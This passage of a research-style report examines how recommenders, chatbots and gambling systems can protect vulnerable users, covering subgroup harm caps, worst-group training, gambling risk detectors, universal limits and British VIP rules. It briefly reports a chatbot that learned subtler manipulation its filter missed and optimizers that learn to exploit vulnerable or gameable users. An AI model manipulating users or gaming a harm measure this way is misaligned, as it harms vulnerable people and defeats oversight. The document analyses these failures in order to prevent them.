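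They also found this in practice with one model, which met the average limit although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make it safer. When they counted every safe reply as zero, so that it could not offset an unsafe one, the number of unsafe replies fell.

Limiting the harm of each reply avoids the need to list the groups. But it protects vulnerable users only if the harm score accounts for who receives the reply. A suggestion to skip lunch might be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with anorexia. Peng and colleagues also aim for safety on "nearly all" prompts, and the exceptions could all come from the same 2% of users.

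### Improving results for the worst-off group

Another approach sets no cap and instead improves the system's results for whichever group does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. It chooses the model's settings, *θ*, to

*minimize over θ the largest value, over all groups g, of E[loss in group g]*

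where loss is a measure of the model's errors.

One of their tests was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird against a land background, so a model could do well by looking at the background instead of the bird. An ordinarily trained model was right 97% of the time on average but only 60% of the time for its worst group. Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy to 85% and kept the average at 97%, but only when combined with a strong penalty that stopped the model from memorizing its training pictures.

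Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted the idea to language models. Their method solves

*minimize over π the maximum over α of Σ α_g L_g(π)*

where *π* is the model, *L_g* is its loss on group *g*'s preferences, and the weights *α_g* add up to 1. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with high losses, so the model learns more from their data.

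Ramesh and colleagues tested their method by training a small model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved results for the worst-off group and narrowed the gap between groups. They acknowledge that concentrating on the worst-off group can lower average performance, and they offer a version that balances that group's results against the average.

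### When vulnerable users score best

These methods help the group that does worst on the chosen measure. If that measure is engagement or approval, vulnerable users may do best on it, so the methods could overlook them. In the earlier chatbot example, 20 of 1,000 users reward harmful encouragement, so they could score high on approval while being harmed.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from gameable users | Rating from the others | Average rating | Worst group's rating |
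|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 | 4 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 | 2 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 | 8 |

Worst-group training favours the last row by a much wider margin than ordinary training does, because targeting doubles the worst group's rating but raises the average by only 0.1. The method was designed to help minorities, but it treats gameable users' dislike of honest advice as a disadvantage to correct, which strengthens the incentive to exploit them.

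Suppose the method used viewing time as its measure instead. If people with an eating disorder watched for 90 minutes a day and others for 30, the others would count as the worst-off group. The system would be optimized to increase the others' viewing time, and nothing in the objective would favor reducing the 90 minutes.

Discovering the groups automatically doesn't solve this. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen et al., 2023) trained a classifier to divide the data into two groups whose rewards differed as much as possible, then penalized the chatbot for the difference. If the reward were engagement, the chatbot could shrink the difference by making everyone else use it as heavily as the heaviest users do.

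The constraint therefore needs a measure of harm or welfare separate from engagement. In the chatbot example, *H_g* could be the share of a group that receives harmful encouragement. A 5% cap would then rule out the last two rows and leave honest advice for everyone, which would lower the average rating by 0.1.

### Choosing a measure of harm

Content labels take the least work of any measure, because a platform can label a video once and count how often each group sees it. But labels can be wrong. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) cites research suggesting that recommenders may associate content promoting eating disorders with content about recovering from them. If labels mix up the two, a cap based on them could hide recovery videos from patients who need them.

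*SafeScreen* (2026), a proposal for choosing videos for vulnerable users, notes that a video that calms one person may disturb another with the same diagnosis. On this view, even a label that is correct for a group overall will not fit some of its members.

Platforms could ask users instead, but people can only report harms they notice, as users' ratings of conversations with Claude suggest. Outcomes such as questionnaire scores, missed rent or requests to be barred from gambling are closer to the harm itself, but they are slower and more intrusive to collect and have many causes besides the product. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that any system balancing engagement against another objective needs extra data to measure that objective.

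Outcome measures also need a baseline. Suppose 30% of people with a gambling disorder would be in serious distress in a given month even if a betting app sent them nothing. No policy could then meet a 5% cap on distress in this group, so the multiplier would rise every round and the system would give up more and more engagement.

It would be better to define *H_g* as the harm the system adds. If 33% of group members who get personalized offers are in distress, compared with 30% of randomly chosen members who get none, *H_g* is three percentage points. This comparison would also help separate targeting from self-selection, so a company that enforced a cap on *H_g* would learn how much of the harm its system causes.

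Optimization rewards a system for exploiting gaps in whatever measure of harm is used. In the 2024 experiment, for example, the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. Developers would need to check the system regularly against a second measure that is not used in training.

### Constraints on working recommenders

YouTube already uses constraints on a large scale. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe its Automated Constraint Targeting system, which keeps secondary measures above minimum levels while the ranking pursues a main objective. The ranking formula contains a weight for each secondary measure, and the system looks for the smallest weights that keep every measure above its minimum:

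*minimize ‖W‖² subject to S_i(W) ≥ ε_i for every measure i*

*W* is the list of weights, and *S_i(W)* is the level that measure *i* reaches with them.

To estimate that level, YouTube shows two randomly chosen videos in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests. For any set of weights, engineers can calculate which video in each pair would have ranked higher, then average the measure over the higher-ranked videos. The system repeats the process about once a day. Across 100 past experiments, its estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual changes.

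In a live test, engineers changed the ranking model in a way they knew would lower one measure. The measure fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight, but by only 2.25% when the system chose the weight. The constraint prevented most of the drop, though the remaining fall was still larger than the roughly 0.8% change caused by routine retraining. Chang and colleagues do not report how much the correction reduced the main objective.

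Constraints can also be written instructions. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to reorder the videos YouTube had suggested in 9,848 viewing sessions from 97 Americans. They asked only for a good match with the person's viewing history in one prompt, and in the other they also asked the model to broaden the range of viewpoints and move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

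The main results are for people with right-leaning viewing histories. The scores give the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video. A random order would score 0.5, and YouTube's own order scored 0.48.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the viewing history | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Match it, with constraints | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

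Ghasemian and colleagues scored each ranking by how highly it placed the video most similar to what the person watched next. The constraints lowered this score by 0.07 to 0.09. The constrained rankings still did at least as well as YouTube's order, but that is an easy standard to meet because YouTube does not rank by similarity.

A language model labeled the videos, and human judges agreed with only 62% of those it flagged as conspiratorial or extreme. An instruction also contains no limit *ε*, so nothing guarantees that exposure stays below a particular level.

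Neither study tests whether constraints protect psychologically vulnerable users. YouTube's minimums apply to platform-wide metrics, not to groups of users, and the reranking study concerns political content.

### The nearest tests for vulnerable users

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *SafeCRS*, which sets limits for each individual. They took requests for films and games from Reddit and used a language model to infer what each person might need to avoid, for example because of a history of self-harm or a phobia of needles. They then trained small models to recommend titles that respected those limits.

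In the film test, 35% of GPT-5.2's top five recommendations broke the person's limit, compared with 1.2% for the trained model that was best at finding suitable films. That model's top ten included 11% of the films Reddit users had suggested, while GPT-5.2's included 14%. The difference in how often the two models broke the limit overstates what the constraint achieved, because GPT-5.2 had no special training for the task. The same small model broke the limit 22% of the time before training.

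Human judges found violations in fewer than 0.5% of the recommendations from two of the trained models, so the evidence for the improvement does not come only from automatic labels. But the judges assessed whether the films were suitable, not how people felt after watching them.

*First, do no harm* deals directly with people at risk of suicide. It adjusts each film's score as follows:

*new score = predicted interest − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × therapeutic value*

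With *α* and *β* both set to 0.2, a bleak thriller with a predicted interest of 0.8, a risk of 0.8 and a therapeutic value of 0.2 scores 0.68 for a person in extreme crisis. A comedy with 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8 on the same measures scores 0.74 and ranks above it. For someone who is not in crisis, vulnerability is zero and the thriller still ranks higher.

In simulations, the share of harmful films in the top ten fell from 9.2% to zero for users at the highest level of vulnerability. The standard measure of ranking accuracy fell by about a third, from 0.220 to 0.150, which the researchers consider acceptable. That measure is based on how well rankings match people's past ratings, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that someone in crisis is worse off.

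The same labels lowered the films' scores and determined which films counted as harmful, so the drop to zero is less impressive than it looks. A language model produced those labels from plot summaries. The researchers assigned the vulnerability levels themselves, and no patients took part.

None of these four studies applied a subgroup constraint to real users with a known vulnerability and measured how they fared. No published trial appears to have done so either.

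### Overlapping groups and small samples

Capping the rate of harm in each group does not necessarily protect people who belong to two groups, because a group's average can hide harm to a smaller group within it, just as the average over all users can. Suppose 200 users have a gambling disorder and 200 are severely lonely, with 20 people in both groups. If the system harms ten of those 20 and nobody else, each group meets a 5% cap, but the rate of harm among people with both problems is 50%.

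The company could add a cap for the overlap, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added marker. Ten yes-or-no markers produce 1,024 combinations, so an app with 10,000 users would average fewer than ten people per combination. In practice, the company would have to limit its caps to the combinations where it has most reason to expect harm.

Small groups also make harm difficult to measure. Suppose a company sets a 5% cap on the share of vulnerable users its system may harm, then checks 20 of them. The system passes if it harmed no more than one. If the true rate were 15%, three times the cap, the system would still pass about 18% of the time.

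A stricter rule requires strong evidence that harm is below the cap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a chatbot against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of harm, then releases it only if the chatbot passes a test on data kept out of training. The paper limits average harm, but a company could run the same kind of test on a subgroup.

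To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of a group's members are harmed, a company would need to check 59 members and find no cases. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample would need about 3,000 people to include 59 of them. A 1% cap would require checking 299 members, or a sample of about 15,000 people. A large platform could easily sample that many, but a small companion app might not have enough users.

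A model can also stay within a harm limit on its training data but exceed it on new data. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' bird models, accuracy for the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, compared with one point lower for the largest group. They propose adding *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the group's size and *C* is a constant the developer chooses. A group of 100 then gets ten times the safety margin of a group of 10,000.

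### Harms that appear months later

Multipliers work best when harm shows up quickly. If a company updates its system every day but measures harm with a questionnaire six months after a user joins, it sets today's multiplier based on the effects of roughly 180 earlier versions.

YouTube's method also assumes that engineers can calculate each measure video by video. This works for likes, since each like belongs to one video, but a relapse after six months of viewing can't be assigned to one video in the same way. The company would have to use early signs that predict later harm, and the constraint's effectiveness would depend on how accurate those predictions were.

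Once a company discovers a delayed harm, it may be able to respond without retraining its model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between helpfulness and harm while the model writes its reply, leaving the model unchanged. This could protect new users sooner after the harm is discovered, but discovering it would still take months.

Changing preferences create a further difficulty. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, consider a platform that never recommends harmful items, although users can find them elsewhere. Let *p* be the chance that a user accepts a recommendation, and *q* the chance that someone who rejects it picks something harmful instead. With a penalty *λ* on harm, the objective is

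*p − λ(1 − p)q = p(1 + λq) − λq*

If *q* is fixed, increasing *p* always improves the objective, however large *λ* is. The best policy is therefore to maximize clicks, as it would be with no penalty. A company could still truthfully say that its objective includes a penalty for harm.

In reality, what people watch can change what they want, so *q* depends on the recommendations. A feed might ban posts that promote anorexia but recommend strict diet videos, which could make a user more likely to look for pro-anorexia posts elsewhere. To reduce that risk, the system has to account for changes in preferences when it chooses what to recommend.

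Chee and colleagues simulated this with 100 users and 100 action films, and counted films with the most severe parental warnings as harmful. A policy that planned for changes in preferences had a 5.5% chance of choosing a harmful film, compared with 7.1% for a policy that treated preferences as fixed. It also increased engagement, raising the chance of a click from 78% to 81%. The initial preferences came from real film ratings, but the researchers assumed how viewing would change them, so the size of the benefit on a real platform is unknown.

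## Identifying vulnerable users, and protections that do not require it

A cap on harm to people with a gambling disorder works only if the company knows which users have the disorder. Gambling operators have the most practice at identifying these users, partly because countries such as Britain, Sweden and Spain require them to assess customers' risk. *Identifying High-Risk Players in Online Casinos* (2026) reports that operators in many American states are typically not required to use evidence-based indicators to do so. The alternative is to protect every user, which doesn't require identifying anyone.

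### How a risk score works

To build a detector, an operator first needs labels that mark some past customers as problem gamblers. It then describes each customer's behaviour in numbers, called features, and fits a model that turns them into a risk score. Customers whose score passes a threshold get an intervention, such as a warning, a phone call, a stop on bonuses or a closed account. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* describes a system at the Norwegian betting company Rikstoto that reassesses customers daily, so a person can move between risk groups within a month.

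Companies seldom publish their formulas, but France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, published its own in May 2026. ANJ (2026) reports that the algorithm combines 23 indicators and sorts players into four groups, from recreational to "clearly excessive". The formulas themselves are in ANJ's *Décision N°2026-118 du 19 mai 2026*. One of them measures loss chasing by how quickly a player deposits money. Each run of three deposits within 24 hours adds

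*2 × (1 − hours between the first and third deposit ÷ 24)*

Three deposits in six hours add 1.5 points, and three deposits spread over 18 hours add 0.5.

The ANJ does not know what players earn, so another indicator divides a player's losses over six months by their average deposit. A €600 loss equals 30 deposits for someone who deposits €20 at a time, but only 1.2 for someone who deposits €500. This avoids treating every rich enthusiast as an addict, but it makes a person who deposits a month's wages at once and loses them look safe.

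In the second half of 2025 the algorithm flagged 600,000 players, or 8.7% of those registered, and classed half of them as clearly excessive. Operators identified only 89,000 in 2025, up from 31,000 in 2024. The flagged players provided 60% of operators' revenue, on average nearly 16 times as much per person as other players. Part of that gap arises because the algorithm uses deposits and losses as indicators. The ANJ checked its scores against the Problem Gambling Severity Index but did not include the error rates in the decision, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many of the 600,000 have a gambling problem.

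### What the labels miss

Operators already record self-exclusion, which makes it a convenient label for gambling harm. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, a review, found that several studies infer harm from self-exclusions and closed accounts. But many people in trouble never exclude themselves, and some who do have barely gambled. *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study of 7,732 self-excluders. Among those who chose a six-month exclusion, half had held their account for less than a week, and almost a fifth had less than a day of gambling activity.

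Questionnaires measure the problem more directly, but only among people who answer them. In 2017 the consultancy PwC concluded that British operators could accurately detect problem gamblers from data they already held. It had sent a survey to more than 160,000 customers and used records from about 10,000 respondents, or 6%. If the customers with the most severe gambling problems ignored the survey, the detector was developed without examples of their accounts.

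Careless answers add errors too. Auer and Griffiths excluded 519 of their 2,130 players for finishing the nine questions in under a minute. The 519 included eight of the ten players with the maximum score of 27. Those eight had presumably pressed "almost always" nine times without reading the questions.

The questionnaire also covers a year of gambling with any company, whereas the features often cover a month with one. A customer who loses heavily elsewhere can therefore have a high questionnaire score but little activity in the account being analysed. The French algorithm also misses gambling elsewhere, because it scores each player separately at each operator. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) describes vulnerability to addiction as a state that fluctuates, so a label that was correct in spring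 may be wrong by autumn.

### How accurate the detectors are

Companies that sell or use detectors advertise high accuracy. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) lists claimed accuracies of more than 80%, 87% (Mindway AI) and more than 90% (the betting company Entain). Nobody has independently reviewed these claims. Accuracy is also a poor measure, because if 10% of customers have a problem, a detector that never flags anyone is 90% accurate.

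Auer and Griffiths's results show how misleading accuracy can be. They trained several models on the accounts of 963 North American online gamblers, about 17% of whom were problem gamblers, and tested the models on a fifth of the sample.

| Model | Accuracy | Problem gamblers caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67% | 52% | 23% |
| Random forest | 82% | 10% | 27% |
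| Gradient boosting | 83% | 17% | 36% |
| Support vector machine | 83% | 3% | 17% |

The support vector machine ties for the highest accuracy because it flags almost nobody. Logistic regression identifies half of the problem gamblers, but its flags are right only slightly more often than random picks. The test included fewer than 200 people, so all these figures are rough.

*Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites. Its models ranked a random high-risk customer above a random other customer about 75% of the time. One month of records worked as well as six. *Insights into the temporal dynamics of identifying problem gambling* (Andersson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that 30 days of Swedish casino data were enough, so operators do not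 need to wait long before checking for problem gambling.

According to the University of Sydney's summary of the Australian study, the models identified 65–76% of high-risk customers and correctly classified 71–84% of the rest as not high-risk. *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Murch, French and Kairouz, 2025) reports that Canadian online gamblers wanted a system to identify at least 74% of people at risk, and correctly classify at least 69% of the others, before anyone uses it. The Australian models roughly meet that standard.

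A detector can also become less reliable over time. *Online Gambling Detection Systems* (Ajhari, Aji and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two established models in which all ten indicators of problem gambling shifted between 2019 and 2022. Adjusting the thresholds restored the original performance, but an operator has to collect new questionnaires to know that the thresholds need adjusting.

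### When vulnerable users are rare

Suppose the app from the first example, with 200 vulnerable people among its 10,000 users, has a detector that catches 80% of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not vulnerable | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Of the 650 users the detector flags, only 160, about a quarter, are vulnerable. It misses another 40 vulnerable users, who get no protection. Wrong flags outnumber right ones because there are 49 times as many non-vulnerable users as vulnerable ones.

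These error rates are lower than the published ones. The best Australian figures are 76% of problem gamblers caught and 84% of other users correctly left unflagged. At those rates, the app would flag 152 people correctly and 1,568 wrongly, so 9% of its flags would be right. At the Canadian gamblers' minimum standard, about 5% would be right. In the Australian study, between a third and a half of flags were right, but only because problem gamblers made up far more than 2% of its sample.

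A detector's flags are more often correct where more users are vulnerable. Ghaharian and colleagues cite a worldwide estimate that about 16% of people who play online casino games or slots are problem gamblers. If 1,600 of the 10,000 users were vulnerable, the same detector would flag 1,280 people correctly and 420 wrongly, so about three-quarters of its flags would be correct. It would miss the other 320 vulnerable users.

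Lowering the threshold means missing fewer vulnerable users but wrongly flagging more of the others. If the app with 200 vulnerable users caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of its other users, it would miss only ten vulnerable people but bother 1,960 others unnecessarily.

### Profiting from the people a detector misses

Protecting only flagged users still rewards an optimizer for finding the vulnerable users who weren't flagged. In the earlier promotion example, an offer costs $10 and brings in an extra $60 from a vulnerable customer and $8 from an ordinary one. If the company bars offers to all 650 flagged users, it still makes a $50 profit on each offer to the 40 vulnerable users it missed.

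Sending the offer to all 9,350 unflagged users would lose money, so the optimizer has to find the 40 vulnerable users among them. It may be able to do this because it has data on how people respond to offers, which the detector lacks. Suppose that 30 of the 40, along with 70 other unflagged users, bet within an hour of receiving a trial bonus. Sending the offer to these 100 people earns $1,360. Vulnerable people make up 30% of the recipients and 2% of all users, a concentration ratio of 15. The company can still truthfully report that no flagged user received an offer.

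Vulnerable people whom the detector misses may also look ordinary to the engagement optimizer, especially if both systems use the same records. But the two systems learn to predict different things, and a gambler whose deposits look normal might still respond strongly to a free bet. The optimizer also gets new data with every campaign, while the detector improves only when somebody collects new labels. If the company measures harm only among flagged users, a cap on that harm would not cover the people the detector misses.

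### One score, two uses

A marketing team can target vulnerable users with the same score that a safety team uses to protect them. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* describes models that predict how much customers will bet, as well as models that identify problem gamblers. *Unmasking Risky Habits* notes that the industry also uses machine learning to support designs that push people towards longer and riskier betting.

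In the example, a marketer who sent the promotion to all 650 flagged users would make $8,000 on the 160 vulnerable ones and lose $980 on the other 490. The profit of $7,020 is 70% of what a perfect list of vulnerable customers would bring. Three out of four flags are wrong, which makes the detector a clumsy tool for protection, but it is still excellent for sales because each wrong flag costs the marketer just $2.

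The scores also intrude on privacy. A flag is a guess about someone's mental health, and in this example it is usually wrong. More accurate guesses tend to need more personal data. Ghaharian and colleagues point out that account records leave out people's income, debts and state of mind, and that operators cannot collect much of this information under current social norms.

When Heirene and colleagues added survey answers to the account data, the chance of ranking a high-risk customer above one who was not high-risk rose from about 75% to 85%. Most of the gain came from asking how many betting accounts people held and how satisfied they were with their gambling. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes attempts to identify people at risk by using their online activity outside gambling accounts. If betting companies could use such a system,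 people might become less willing to ask for help on forums.

### Keeping the score away from marketing

Defenders of detection reply that rules can govern how companies use the score. An operator can keep its safety team and that team's data separate from marketing, and give marketers only a list of customers they must not contact. Auer and Griffiths note that many jurisdictions already tie a high-risk score to exclusion from marketing, bonuses or particular games. Such rules would need to be enforced, since customers have already gone to court over profiling, as in the Sky Betting case.

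Even a do-not-contact list lets a marketer guess why people are on it. Adding customers who opted out of marketing for other reasons would make the list less informative. Keeping the scores separate also doesn't stop the optimizer from learning the same patterns from raw deposits, so an auditor has to examine who received offers as well as who saw the scores.

The French system comes close to allowing this. The ANJ receives betting data from every licensed online operator, and its formulas draw on records of bonuses. It could therefore compare the risk scores of players who received bonuses with those of equally heavy players who did not. It has announced a narrower comparison for 2027, between the number of excessive gamblers each operator reports and the number the ANJ's algorithm finds. That should still put pressure on operators that identify few people. The drawback is that a state agency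 can now score millions of people for signs of addiction.

Outside detection is also limited to activity that is recorded. Since 2024 the ANJ has asked France's two gambling monopolies to identify excessive players in shops as well, but the results so far have not been very convincing.

### The case for protecting everyone

Protections that apply to all users cover the 40 people the detector missed and anyone who becomes vulnerable later. They don't require a diagnosis or create a list that a marketer could misuse.

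Protections that do not require identifying vulnerable users also make it harder to treat harm as somebody else's problem. Lakew and Lindner (2025), in *What do they say they are doing?*, examined the plans that 52 Swedish gambling operators wrote in 2020 for protecting customers. On a scale from 0 to 4, the plans averaged 2.67 for monitoring and identifying risk but only 1.62 for engaging with customers before problems developed. Many presented harm as affecting only a small vulnerable group, which Lakew and Lindner think subtly justifies minimal, narrow measures.

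A universal measure can help vulnerable users most without knowing who they are. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content, *p* is the chance that an item keeps the user watching on impulse. Suppose an app adds breaks that let users reconsider, so that nobody watches more than five unwanted items in a visit. With the same values as before, the effect on two users would be:

| *p* | Unwanted items, no breaks | Unwanted items, with breaks | Welfare, no breaks | Welfare, with breaks |
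|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 9 | 9.03 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 4.3 | −9 | 5.7 |

The break hardly affects the first user and greatly helps the second, if the interruption itself does no harm and people use it to leave. They may instead dismiss it, as Pearson did with DraftKings' safer-gambling message.

Spending limits are harder to design. Ghaharian and colleagues note that few customers use voluntary limits, so a default limit, which applies unless the customer changes it, would reach many more people. A delay before any increase takes effect would stop someone from raising the limit during a losing streak. But the level is hard to set, because a low limit disrupts people who are in no danger and a high one never affects many of those who need it. One study that Auer and Griffiths cite found a higher risk of gambling problems among online casino players who lost €26 or more a month.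 A limit at that level would interrupt many people who can easily afford to spend €30 in an evening.

A company could instead change the objective for everyone, ranking posts by what people value on reflection rather than by clicks. In the example from Anwar and colleagues, this would put the lecture above the prank video for both users. The user with strong self-control already saw the lecture first, so nothing would change for them. The other user might leave for an app that puts the prank first, and would then be no better off.

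### Simulations of varied feeds and habit

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, tested in simulation whether a more varied feed would reduce compulsive viewing. They used records from two short-video datasets, one with 10,000 volunteers and one with 1,411 users, to fit the equation

*appeal of a video = aC − ½bC² + wCT*

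Here *C* is based on how long the person watches the current video, and *T* on how long they have already watched in that session. If *w* is positive, earlier viewing makes the next video more appealing, which Xu and colleagues treat as addiction. On average *w* was positive in both datasets. The appeal of watching peaked after 6.7 minutes in the first dataset and 4.9 minutes in the second, then fell as people tired.

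They next trained a language model to imitate users' viewing times and gave it sessions reordered to show videos from less popular categories earlier. The peak came after about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and *w* became negative.

No real person watched the reordered feeds. The same equation also served as the reward for training the simulated users and the measure of their addiction, so the test was not independent. "Addiction" here means momentum within a session, which could equally describe someone enjoying a run of good videos. People may also have less appetite for unpopular categories. Xu and colleagues leave the trade-off between variety and engagement to later work.

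Their conclusion also suggests another dual use, in which platforms could use the simulator to schedule videos for adults so that they keep coming back without burning out. It identifies similar content as a main cause of fatigue, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that similar content prolongs viewing. If similarity tires people, a varied feed might keep some of them watching longer.

Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulated how a recommender and a user's habits interact. Each artificial user combines a planning system, which works out the consequences of an action, with a habit system, which repeats what has paid off before:

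*value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value*

A recommender learns which of four kinds of content the user finds most rewarding. Short use brings moderate rewards, while prolonged use risks harmful after-effects. In 900 runs per setting, more users found the best long-run strategy when *β* was higher. Many more failed to find it when the researchers hid the healthy state from them, which kept them from learning that they could reach it.

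The recommender reliably found the content each user liked best, which allowed it to steer them towards overuse. Bolis and colleagues count any user who does not follow the best strategy as addicted, a definition that would include most people much of the time. They did not test varied ranking or any other remedy. But poor information harmed even users who could plan, which suggests that making the alternatives to scrolling more visible is worth trying for all users.

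### Comparing the costs

Both approaches burden people who need no protection. In 2025, France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, and the gambling ombudsman received messages from players who were surprised to get warnings. The ANJ took this as a sign that operators were doing more, but some of the warnings may have been false alarms.

In the example with 10,000 users, suppose each wrong flag costs a person the equivalent of $10 in lost offers and annoyance. The detector's 490 wrong flags then cost $4,900 in total, the same as a universal measure that costs each of the 9,800 ordinary users 50 cents. Because the detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary users, the universal measure costs them less in total whenever its cost per person is below 5% of the cost of a wrong flag. If a less accurate detector wrongly flagged 16% of them, a universal measure could cost each person up to $1.60 without costing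 more in total.

The universal measure must also be effective. It reaches all 200 vulnerable users, while the detector reaches 160, so it prevents more harm than the targeted measure only if it is more than 80% as effective per person. A short pause may burden users little but not be effective enough, while a strict spending cap may be effective enough but burden users too much. Lakew and Lindner report a related criticism, that population-wide measures suit gambling poorly because a small share of gamblers suffer much of the harm.

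A company can combine both approaches, with mild limits for everyone and personal contact for people with high scores. The University of Sydney's summary recommends using scores to guide proportionate support, not to label customers as problem gamblers. If a score is wrong, a phone call does less damage than a closed account. The universal limits also reduce what the optimizer can gain from anyone the detector missed. If they cut the extra revenue from a vulnerable customer from $60 to $9, each $10 offer would lose money, and the optimizer would gain nothing by finding the remaining 40 customers.

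## What happened when regulators and courts imposed limits

Britain tightened its rules on gambling companies' VIP schemes in 2020. The change is the closest thing to a natural experiment on limiting how companies treat their most profitable customers, because researchers can compare what happened before and after it. Most other legal limits are newer, and there is less evidence of their effects.

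### What the British rules require

The Gambling Commission introduced the rules on 31 October 2020, after figures released that January showed how heavily some operators relied on VIPs. Its chief executive, Neil McArthur, threatened to ban VIP schemes if operators did not improve, according to Racing Post's *Gambling Commission issues final warning to industry over VIP schemes*.

Before an operator gives a customer VIP status, the Gambling Commission expects the operator to establish that the customer can afford and sustain the spending, look for signs of gambling harm or vulnerability, and obtain up-to-date evidence of the customer's identity, occupation and source of funds.

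The Gambling Commission's *High Value Customers* guidance (2020) sets out how to apply these checks. An operator can't rely on a general estimate of someone's wealth, and it should be cautious about redundancy pay or an inheritance because these are one-off payments. It must review each VIP at least every three months and suspend the status of anyone who fails a check. If a customer has previously self-excluded, a senior executive must approve their VIP membership, and the operator must limit their deposits or spending. Account managers may not become a customer's "friend or confidant".

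A risk score leaves anyone it misses eligible for bonuses, whereas the VIP rules exclude customers from VIP rewards if they will not provide the required information. Under the guidance, though, operators are responsible only for what they knew or could reasonably have found out.

### How far membership fell

The Gambling Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP Scheme Monitoring* reports what a sample of operators said about their schemes.

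| | Before the rules | After the rules, 2021 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes with figures | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Total members | 42,349 | 1,711 | 1,616 |
| Average members per scheme | 1,925 | 95 | 90 |
| Median members per scheme | 166 | 36 | 66 |
| Members of the largest scheme | 22,000 | 529 | 333 |

Total membership fell by 96%, but that figure exaggerates what happened at a typical operator. One scheme had more than half of all members before the rules, and four fewer schemes supplied figures afterwards. The median scheme shrank by 79% and has since grown, but is still less than half its original size. The Gambling Commission also had to replace some operators that had stopped trading between the two surveys. The Commission itself estimated the initial fall at 90%, as quoted in SBC News' *UKGC hails deep impact of VIP rules but warns of land-based liabilities*.

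The industry's voluntary measures had already cut VIP membership by 70% when the Commission announced the rules, Racing Post reported, so the rules did not cause all of the 90% fall. If both figures use the same baseline, 70 of every 100 VIPs had left before the rules began and another 20 left afterwards. But the operators made the earlier cuts while their regulator was pressing them to act, so the threat of regulation probably contributed to those too.

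By 2023–24, VIP schemes brought in only a small share of most operators' income. Twelve operators gave the Gambling Commission figures for gross gambling yield, the money left after paying out winnings. VIPs provided £63 million, or 3% of the total. The share was 30% at one operator and over 10% at two others, and all three were land-based casinos. The casinos' yield from VIPs rose from £19 million to £52 million in two years, while the online operators' fell from £16 million to £11 million. David Taylor, the Commission's head of evidence, attributed the casinos' reliance on VIPs to wealthy customers from overseas.

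In the 2020 data, VIPs made about a third of deposits at the average operator. The 3% figure is a share of yield rather than deposits, and the operators differ too, so the comparison is only rough, but the drop is consistent with the fall in membership. Only one operator in the 2024 survey said it had closed its scheme because of the rules, so most found they could run a much smaller one.

### Whether harm fell too

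The Gambling Commission acknowledges that it cannot monitor whether VIPs are experiencing gambling harm. Its best substitute is a count of its cases in which someone alleged that a VIP scheme had contributed to a customer's gambling. It found 44 such cases among those it considered in 2018 and 2019, but only two among those from 2022 and 2023. Some harm takes years to come to light, so the later count is incomplete.

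Cases fell by about the same proportion as membership. If each VIP's chance of ending up in a case had stayed the same, a 90% fall in membership would have reduced 44 cases to about four, and a 96% fall to about two. There is therefore no sign that schemes became safer for the people still in them, although two cases are too few to rule it out. Even so, if VIP treatment is harmful, giving it to far fewer people should reduce the total harm.

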